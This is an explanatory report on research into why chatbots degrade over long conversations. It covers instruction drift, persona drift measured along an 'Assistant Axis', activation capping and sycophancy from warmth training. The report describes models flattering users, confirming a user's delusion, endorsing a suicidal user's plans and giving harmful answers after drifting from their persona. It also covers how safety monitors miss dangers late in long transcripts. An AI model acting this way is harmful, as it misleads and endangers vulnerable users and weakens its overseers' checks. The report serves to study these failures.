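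Answers to real patients' questions also got worse early and then levelled off. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that on its test of medical questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points on the first question to 59.0 on the second and then stayed roughly level. Follow-up questions may be harder, though, and a drop after one question is weak evidence about the effect of a hundred.

Programming is different because mistakes can stay in the program. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, as a user asked for one change after another. Over eight turns, between 40% and 73% of the programs lost something that had worked, and later turns rarely repaired it. This resembles the opening arithmetic, since each change is another chance to break something.

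### Fading instructions

One explanation for decline in long conversations is that the model gives less weight to its early instructions, such as the system prompt. Each time a language model generates a token, it assigns a weight to every token so far, a process called attention. The weights can differ, but they add up to 1. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights on its tokens. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 10% of the total in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000.

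In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, the best-known test of this idea, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each round (one turn from each side), they asked one copy a test question and used a short program to score how well the answer followed that copy's prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both released in 2023, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

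Li and colleagues then tracked attention in a smaller model of the same family, LLaMA2-7B. The system prompt's share of attention fell, but not in the pattern expected if attention were spread evenly over the text. It stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They wrote that this shows only that the model's attention to the system prompt and its adherence to instructions decline together. When they artificially increased attention to the system prompt, the chatbot stayed closer to its instructions, with less harm to its other abilities than under two alternative methods. That makes it more likely that declining attention is part of the cause, at least in models of that generation.

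Later work has found similar drift in newer models. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research by Robinette and colleagues in which models of several designs followed instructions less well as conversations grew. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined persona drift in 23 recent models continuing long programming sessions and found substantial drift in some. Restating the instructions restored the assistant's usual manner in every model, which fits the idea that the old instructions had lost their influence. But replacing older parts of the context with a summary did not reliably help, as it should have if the amount of text were the only problem.

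Repeating information also had mixed success in the tests of Laban and colleagues. When the user restated every piece of the task in a last message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored when given the whole task in one message. Forgetting cannot account for the remaining gap, because the last message contained all the information. The conversation still differed from the single-message test in its history, which included the model's own earlier attempts.

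Fading attention also does not explain well why limits that come from post-training would fail, because a conversation does not change that training. Attention could still matter indirectly, for example if the model gave less weight to the opening message, where the harmful purpose was clearest. Salmani and Lewis mention uneven attention as a possible contributor but did not test it.

### Imitation of earlier replies

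A model may also get worse as a conversation goes on because it imitates its own earlier replies, as Anthropic suggested about Claude. The most direct test is to take a finished conversation, change only the chatbot's earlier replies, and see whether the ending improves.

In their 2026 experiment, Li and colleagues replaced every model reply except the last with the single word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 2.7 points. The models had lost about 19 points on average when they received the task in pieces, so removing their earlier replies recovered roughly a seventh of that loss.

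The small average combines large gains and large losses. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that called for commands to other software, and fell by 13 on programming, where the model presumably needed its earlier code. On tasks with a clear right or wrong result, removing the model's earlier replies turned half of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse without its own replies. The 2.7-point average probably understates the harm that bad replies do, because the edit also removed good ones.

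To separate the effect of content from that of length, Li and colleagues also compared the single word with the same word repeated to the length of the original reply, using a subset of 264 conversations. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short filler and 6.8 with the long one, which suggests that the gain came from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the conversation.

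They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, changing a single reply improved the result. Replies near the end mattered no more than replies further back, so one early mistake can affect an answer many turns later.

Real conversations contain errors of this kind too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that mistakes, invented facts and quirks of style spread from a model's past replies into new ones. Shortening the old replies to one-sentence summaries often did not make the new answers worse.

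Models also copy their conversation partners. In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment, one chatbot gradually began to follow the instructions given to the other. It had never seen those instructions, so it could only have picked them up from the way its partner wrote. A user's way of writing can probably influence a model too. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real users' transcripts in *DelusionEval* and found that extra context made some harmful behaviours more frequent in GPT-5.4, even after they accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

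None of these experiments edited the replies in a conversation like those of Salmani and Lewis. A natural reading of their results is that the model imitates its own earlier replies, since each unsafe reply makes the next one more likely to be unsafe. But nobody has yet removed the first unsafe reply from such a conversation to see whether the model recovers.

### Training on short examples

Fading attention and imitation describe how a long context affects a model, but how far the model gives way may depend on its training. Salmani and Lewis write that most safety training uses short, single-prompt examples. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) noted a broader gap, between most training data and the way people use the models, when it gave an award to the paper by Laban and colleagues.

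Training on longer conversations helps, as expected if short training examples are the problem. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on tasks split into more and more pieces, and rewards it both for correct answers and for holding back when it can't yet answer. The score on split tasks rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. This doesn't prove that short examples caused the original weakness, since extra practice can help with a problem that has another cause. Companies rarely disclose how many long conversations their training data contains, so outsiders can't compare models by this measure.

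Giving different models the same history provides better evidence that training matters. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) wrote a 116-turn conversation, counting both sides, between a chatbot and an invented user who comes to believe that reality is a simulation. They had five models continue it from the beginning, from turn 50 or from the end, and human raters scored the replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly as it grew, apparently because they had more evidence that something was wrong.

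All five models read the same text, including the same bad replies presented as their own, but not all of them got worse. This rules out the claim that longer context, or imitation of earlier bad replies, always weakens a model's guardrails. The comparison used only one invented user, and it can't identify which part of the training caused the difference.

### Filters that see one message at a time

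The last explanation is that turn-level filters miss dangers spread over several messages, as with the goodbye letter to a sister.

This cannot explain the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured, because no filter was running and the models themselves gave the unsafe replies. But Salmani and Lewis's data do show how such a filter could make matters worse. They used Llama Guard to label both the simulated user's messages and the replies. Early on, it marked many of the user's messages unsafe. After some 15 to 20 exchanges, it marked about half or more of them safe, while the replies kept getting worse. A filter that checked only the user's messages would therefore have raised fewer alarms just when it was needed more. Salmani and Lewis caution that a message marked safe may still pursue the harmful aim, for instance by referring back to something said earlier.

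Filtering the model's replies might have worked better, but this experiment can't show by how much. Llama Guard also judged which replies were unsafe, so using it as the filter would have caught every unsafe reply by definition.

Laboratory tests rarely include a company's own filters. Researchers usually reach a model through an API, a connection meant for programmers, which may leave out instructions and safeguards that the consumer product has. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the API and the consumer interface, notes that researchers almost never use the consumer interface. A test through the API could therefore make a product look safer or less safe than it is.

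A filter that read the entire conversation would not have this blind spot, but if the filter is itself a language model, length may affect it too. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when the actions came late in a long transcript.

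## How emotional conversation shifts the model away from its trained persona

The tests so far judged models by what they wrote. If a model is open, meaning anyone can download it, researchers can also record the numbers it computes as it produces each word. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used these numbers to measure how close a model stayed to its trained assistant persona. The model stayed close when users wanted help with code and moved away when they confided in it or questioned it about its own nature. Unlike Salmani and Lewis's simulated user, these users weren't pressing for anything harmful.

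### A direction for the assistant

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses to compute new ones. Each list is a vector, or a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and some character traits correspond to directions in that space. For example, researchers can make the model's replies more or less sycophantic by shifting the activations one way or the other along such a direction.

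Anthropic calls these directions persona vectors. To find one, researchers have a model answer the same questions when told to show a trait and when told to avoid it. They average the activations for each group of replies and subtract one average from the other. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can use the vector to monitor a trait, or to suppress it by subtracting some of the vector from the activations, without retraining.

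Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, applied the same idea to whole characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each of three open models (Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. Another model picked out the replies that took on the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of those replies to get one vector per role. They also got a vector for the default assistant by asking the same questions without a role.

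Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In all three models this direction ran from fanciful characters such as ghosts and bards to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay about 3% of the range from the evaluators' end, even though they had calculated the direction from the roles alone. On the next most important directions, it lay well inside the range. The biggest difference among the characters therefore seems to be how much they resemble the assistant.

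In another model the main direction might mean something else, so Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

In an invented example with only two numbers per vector, the assistant's average is (8, 3) and the roles' average is (2, 3). The difference is (6, 0), so the axis runs along the first number. A reply with activations (5, 9) has position 5 on the axis, halfway between the roles and the assistant. The 9, which might reflect the topic, doesn't affect the position. This position is called the projection of the activations onto the axis, and it falls when the persona drifts.

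To check whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to the activations while the models generated text. In one test, the system prompt told Qwen to be an economist, and the user asked where it came from. Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in that direction often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt cast them as a villain.

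The axis partly predates post-training. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 along it and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered toward the assistant end, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the assistant persona seems to draw on helpful human characters that the model learned in pretraining.

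In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which is related to the role-play account, into a general theory. They propose that post-training elicits and refines one of the characters the model can already play, but they leave open how much of a model's behaviour this explains. If the theory is broadly right, the other characters are still available after post-training, and a conversation could bring one out.

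### Which conversations moved the models

Lu and colleagues invented 20 users, five each for coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. One of the therapy users was a perfectionist graduate student who wrote late at night, when no therapist was available. Each user had 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of the four areas. A second model wrote the user's messages, and Lu and colleagues repeated the conversations with three different models in that role (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). The tested models had no system prompt.

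Coding conversations stayed near the assistant end throughout. Writing conversations mostly did too, though Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations ended much further away in all three models, whichever model played the user. Llama moved furthest when users questioned it about AI and subjective experience, so distress was not always the strongest influence.

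Lu and colleagues also sorted users' messages by how close the model's next reply was to its trained assistant persona. Replies were close to it after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits. They were farthest from it after users disclosed something painful, demanded that the model stop hedging about itself, or asked what its existence felt like. In one painful disclosure, a user described a pottery class where their hands had shaken badly.

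Therapy-like talk moves a model away from its trained persona, which is a little odd because that persona seems to draw on therapists. This is possibly because users talked to the model as they would to a confidant. In the conversations that went worst, the models replied as devoted companions, which a therapist would not do.

### Gradual drift or a response to the latest message

In its summary of the research, Anthropic writes that models "steadily drift away" during such conversations, and the averages do fall from turn to turn. But Lu and colleagues also found that user messages predicted the model's position in its next reply much better than the change in position since its previous reply, which complicates this account. They based the predictions on some 15,000 user messages, converted into numbers that represent their meaning. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation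 in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in the change (R² of about 0.10).

Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. If each emotional message instead pushed the model a little further from its previous position, the message should predict the change in position well. On Lu and colleagues' reading, the averages fall largely because users' messages become more intimate or more probing as the conversation goes on.

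The two figures are consistent. Suppose the position depended only on the latest message, and the positions of successive replies had a correlation of ρ because people tend to stay on a subject. The position that the latest message produces would then account for (1 − ρ)/2 of the variation in the change between replies. With ρ at 0.8, that is 0.10.

The regression still can't rule out a gradual effect. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, each user message depends on the conversation before it, so it reflects some of that history. The analysis also pooled all four conversation subjects, and part of its success may come from distinguishing messages about code from personal confessions. A better test would put the same message at the end of several different conversations and compare the replies.

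One of their case studies suggests that a model can partly recover within a conversation. When a prompt told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, its position dropped at once, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's position climbed back into the normal range. But its behavior had only partly recovered. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the attempts.

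Whether the shift is sudden or gradual may also depend on the model. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Gemma-3-4B, with a tool that breaks activations into components that people can often interpret. They found components that are active when the model speaks as a character, a state they called Immersive Simulation Mode. With no role assigned, the main component was active in only 4.3% of replies to emotional messages, but the rate was 23% for stress and 16.2% for anger. Some of these replies contained stage directions and other theatrical language. The component was active more often when the emotion concerned the user or the chatbot than when it concerned someone else. Playful messages also raised the rate, to about 6%, so the emotion need not be negative. In longer conversations, Gemma entered this state immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B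 drifted into it over several turns.

*ContextEcho* also found an early shift in long programming sessions, though it measured a milder kind, such as a model naming a favourite programming language when it would normally disclaim any preference. Across 57 real sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shifted after one step of the work and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by the 25th, while Claude Opus 4.1 did not shift within 1,500 steps. Newer models do not always shift less. In a September 2026 extension, the shift was close to zero in GPT-6, small in Claude Fable 5.1 and largest in Claude Opus 5. The measured size of these shifts depends heavily on which model does the scoring, but different scorers mostly agreed on which models shifted more.

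A model can also drift toward its trained persona. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gave three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a sarcastic or a cold persona and followed them for 100 turns. Both personas moved back toward each model's default, and the cold one became more empathetic. Post-training evidently still influences a model when an operator has asked for a different persona. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the user's messages outweighed that influence.

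If the latest message matters most, a cap on conversation length, like the one Microsoft set for Bing, would prevent only some of this drift, because a user can write something very intimate in the first five minutes.

### From position to harmful replies

Leaving the assistant persona is not harmful in itself, since a user may want the model to write as a bard. Lu and colleagues therefore tested whether distance from the persona predicts harmful replies. They combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 openings, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, such as one about carrying out a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was moderate (r between 0.39 and 0.52).

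Squaring those figures shows that position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies. Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model has taken on. The model gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, though the two characters were about equally far from the assistant. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona makes it possible, but not certain, that the model will take on a harmful character.

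This experiment used instructions, not emotional conversation, to distance the model from its trained persona, and its harmful questions asked for dangerous or unethical advice. It therefore can't show how often a model that has drifted in response to someone's distress will fail that person. Lu and colleagues offer case studies of such failures.

In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's replies were cautious at first and described its purpose as providing assistance, but later it claimed that it had never interacted with anyone like this user. Its position on the axis fell slowly over the conversation. Near the end, the user no longer wanted to talk to anybody else and wrote of leaving the world behind. Llama's reply endorsed the idea instead of treating the message as an emergency.

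Qwen failed in similar ways. It promised one isolated user that it would be with them forever, and it missed a possible allusion to suicide. Another user believed they were discovering a new kind of mind and said their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." By then, its position had fallen well below the normal range in both conversations.

These conversations show that such failures can occur even when no one tries to trick the model. Lu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how common the failures are. When the model drifts from its trained persona and gives a bad reply, the drift may not have caused the reply, since the same alarming messages could have produced both.

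A model can also fail without drifting from its trained persona. The woman who asks for help with a goodbye letter to her sister is making a writing request. Most such requests kept the models near the assistant end, so a model could write her the letter while staying fully within its assistant persona.

### Activation capping

Stronger evidence that drift causes harm comes from changing the position and leaving the conversation alone. Constant steering toward the assistant would do this, but it risks damaging the model's other abilities. Lu and colleagues instead developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the position falls too low. At each layer where they used it, they updated the activations by this rule:

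h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed, so the "cap" sets a minimum. Suppose the projection is 2 and τ is 5. The difference is −3, and the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the rule subtracts −3v. This is the same as adding 3v, which raises the projection from 2 to 5. Everything in the activations that does not lie along the axis stays the same. If the projection were 7, the difference would be 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 would be 0, and the rule would change nothing.

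Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to later part of each model. They didn't report capping results for Gemma. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in their collection of default and role-playing replies. This was close to the default assistant's average projection, so the floor probably alters many ordinary replies too.

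Researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's summary gives the figure as roughly 50%. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

The 60% is a relative reduction. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% reduction from a starting rate of 80% would still leave harmful replies to 32% of the prompts. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on this kind of prompt, so the effect might be smaller on other kinds of attack.

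No comparable figure exists for emotional conversations. Lu and colleagues replayed their case studies with capping on and the users' messages unchanged. Llama still offered support, but it now suggested contact with other people and treated the final messages as signs of serious distress. Qwen encouraged the isolated user to connect with others and no longer confirmed the other user's delusion. Because the users' messages were the same, the improvement must come from the capping, which supports the claim that drift contributed to the harm. A real person would have reacted to the better replies, though, and the conversation might have gone differently. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped replies were the best response to someone at risk.

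### Checks by other researchers

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.964, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. They also confirmed that steering affects behaviour. Across nine languages, steering the model toward the assistant end reduced the rate of harmful help under a role-playing prompt from 51% to 23%.

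The axis varied by language, however, and its similarity to the English version ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. In English, Qwen's average default state lay above the floor that Lu and colleagues had set, but in all 30 other languages it lay below. A company that calibrated capping in English would therefore alter ordinary conversations in every other language, most of all in languages with little text on the web. For steering, the English axis still worked nearly as well as each language's own axis, which changed the rate of harmful help by only about two percentage points more.

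*ContextEcho* gives a reason to doubt that the axis captures the whole persona. After a long programming session, steering Qwen 3 32B along the axis moved its position back toward the assistant, but its replies did not regain their usual manner, and their scores fell slightly. This does not contradict the capping results, because the test steered at a single layer and measured expressed preferences instead of harm. However, a developer who monitored only the position could wrongly believe that the persona had returned.

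Two studies of smaller models question whether a single direction can represent a persona or a behavior. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) reports that in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), it took about ten directions to recover most of the available information about a persona. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a search for a direction that corresponds to giving in when a user pushes back. The search found convincing candidates in both models, but they failed a stricter check that a control direction passed. Lu and colleagues agree that a single direction probably misses part of the persona. However, they showed more than a correlation, because changing a model's position along their direction changed its behavior.

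Lu and colleagues tested three open models with simulated users. The models were not among the most capable even in January 2026, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Only a company, or someone with access to its model's activations, can repeat the measurements on a commercial chatbot. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in real products as an open challenge.

Even if capping worked perfectly, it would keep a model in its assistant persona, including any faults that persona has. Danilov and colleagues identified a component in Gemma that makes the model validate and comfort the user. It was active in at least 99.5% of replies to the study's emotional messages, whether the model was playing a role or answering as the default assistant.

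## What training for warmth and approval does to accuracy

Gemma comforts and validates users almost constantly, and this may well come from post-training. Companies can train a model on which replies people prefer, or directly on replies in a friendly style. Either method can make the model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

### How ratings turn into agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives higher scores to replies people tend to prefer. The company then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well.

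Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias among the raters can grow along the way. They start from the usual formula for such choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and rises as r(A) increases relative to r(B).

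In the idealised version of the training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, a slight preference among raters can make a chatbot much more likely to endorse a false belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user states a false belief, which reply A kindly endorses and reply B corrects. If raters prefer A 55% of the time, the formula scores A higher than B by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds that the chatbot endorses the belief by e^(0.2β), where β is how hard the company pushes the chatbot toward high scores. If the chatbot endorsed the belief in 30% of its replies before this training, it does so afterwards in 34% with β at 1, 54% with β at 5, and 76% with β at 10.

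The training multiplies the odds that a chatbot endorses the belief, so it can only amplify a tendency that is already there. If the chatbot never endorsed the belief before training, those odds would stay at zero. Even when most raters prefer the validating reply, training may not make the chatbot agree more, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. For example, if the validating reply beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time but beats a tenth, excellent one only 1% of the time, its average lead in preference strength is slightly negative, and gentle training would make the chatbot agree less.

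Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the chatbot's, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Generating more candidate replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. Training on preferences therefore doesn't always push toward sycophancy, but in the one full comparison they report, the model agreed with false beliefs more often after this training than before.

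Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. They did not test this, but users rate replies to their own messages when they press the thumbs-up button, and OpenAI used those ratings in its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

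### Five models retrained to sound warmer

A model can also become more sycophantic without being trained on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o) on friendlier versions of ordinary replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations that people had shared, making each reply warmer while keeping its facts the same. A check of 50 rewritten replies was meant to confirm that the facts had not changed. The training text therefore taught a warmer style and, as far as anyone could tell, contained no new errors.

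Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a program that compares how likely a text is after words such as "My friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. The researchers then gave the original and retrained versions of each model questions from four tests, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They used 500 questions from each test except the one on conspiracy theories, which has only 125.

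The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average increase at 7.43 points.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example of such an error. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, the original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" together, and wrote that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

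Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference, and when the user expressed admiration for it, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. In another version, the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model then made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

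The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points. The overall average of 7.43 points is below that range, and the gaps for sadness and for false beliefs are near the bottom of it. The detailed results in a preprint (an early public version of the paper), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), help to explain the difference. They break the increase in errors down by model and by what the user added to the question. These are some of them, in percentage points:

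| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Across all the kinds of remark tested, about a third of the model-message combinations show an increase of more than 10 points, and most of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse cases rather than the typical one. For GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the group, the increase was between about 2 and 8 points.

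The effect of sadness is also less general than the average suggests. Of the five models, it was large in Qwen and both Llama models. In Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the gap was smaller with sadness alone than with the bare question.

### Ruling out other causes

Retraining can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models mostly kept their general ability, doing about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and a set of mathematical problems, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Reply length also explains little of the gap in accuracy. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies were slightly less accurate, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

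They also tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. The refusal rate changed by less than two percentage points in every model. GPT-4o, for example, refused 98.7% of the requests before the retraining and 98.5% after.

This is the most worrying of the controls, because many safety tests measure refusals. A company that retrained its chatbot to sound friendlier and then ran such a test would find nothing wrong. The test cannot detect when the chatbot fails to correct someone who feels low and believes that the Earth is flat, because that person has not asked for anything it should refuse. The same would be true for a user with a mistaken idea about a medicine.

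The best evidence that warmth itself was responsible comes from training three of the models, Qwen, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, to give concise, emotionally neutral replies instead. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold training replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If writing the warm replies had introduced factual mistakes, the cold models should have learned many of them too, so bad data is unlikely to explain the warm models' errors. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth.

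Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of training the models for it. The effect was weaker and less consistent. Qwen's error rate rose by about 4 percentage points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78% to 83%. Its accuracy fell when the user was both sad and mistaken, but only by about 4 points.

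All these tests used single messages, so they cannot show whether a long conversation makes the problem worse. Companies also use more elaborate training than this experiment did, and may correct for the side effects. OpenAI and others have replaced the models tested, and nobody has published the same experiment on the current ones. The result probably applies best to small companies that retrain an existing model as a friend or counsellor, since that is close to what Ibrahim and colleagues did.

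### What sycophantic replies do to users' judgement

There is usually no established answer to who was right in a quarrel, so a chatbot's reply is harder to check than a factual claim about Hitler. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that the writer behaved badly in every case. Eleven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

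They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, GPT-4o was told to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and wrote to the other party. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an approving one.

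One of those experiments varied the tone of a reply separately from whether it took the user's side. Approval affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference compared with a machine-like one. Telling people that a human had written the reply also made no difference to its influence. If the result for tone holds more widely, making a chatbot sound colder would not protect users from replies that take their side.

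The experiments had no neutral condition because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore compare a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that takes the other side. They can't show whether people who consult a sycophantic chatbot end up with worse judgement than people who consult nobody.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) made that comparison and got a more reassuring result. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, they talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for some decisions and decided alone for others. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22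 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than when they decided alone. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse.

Instructions to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but people still did not end up further apart than when they decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users pick up useful information from the chatbot and allow for its bias. Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 38% still went against the user's view, and the user might not have thought of them alone. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations also lasted about three minutes, and few people have much pride at stake in a tax estimate.

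A chatbot can mislead someone even if everything it says is true. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is that they go up by two. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave each person two more sequences. If it gave 8-10-12 to someone with that guess, the sequence fitted both the guess and the real rule.

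Such a sequence makes the guess look better supported than it is. Suppose 8-10-12 is ten times as likely to come up under "goes up by two" as under "all even", because the narrower rule allows far fewer sequences. Someone who starts out undecided between the two rules and sees two such sequences will reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong one. That would be rational if the sequences were a random sample, but the person doesn't realise that the chatbot picked them to fit the guess.

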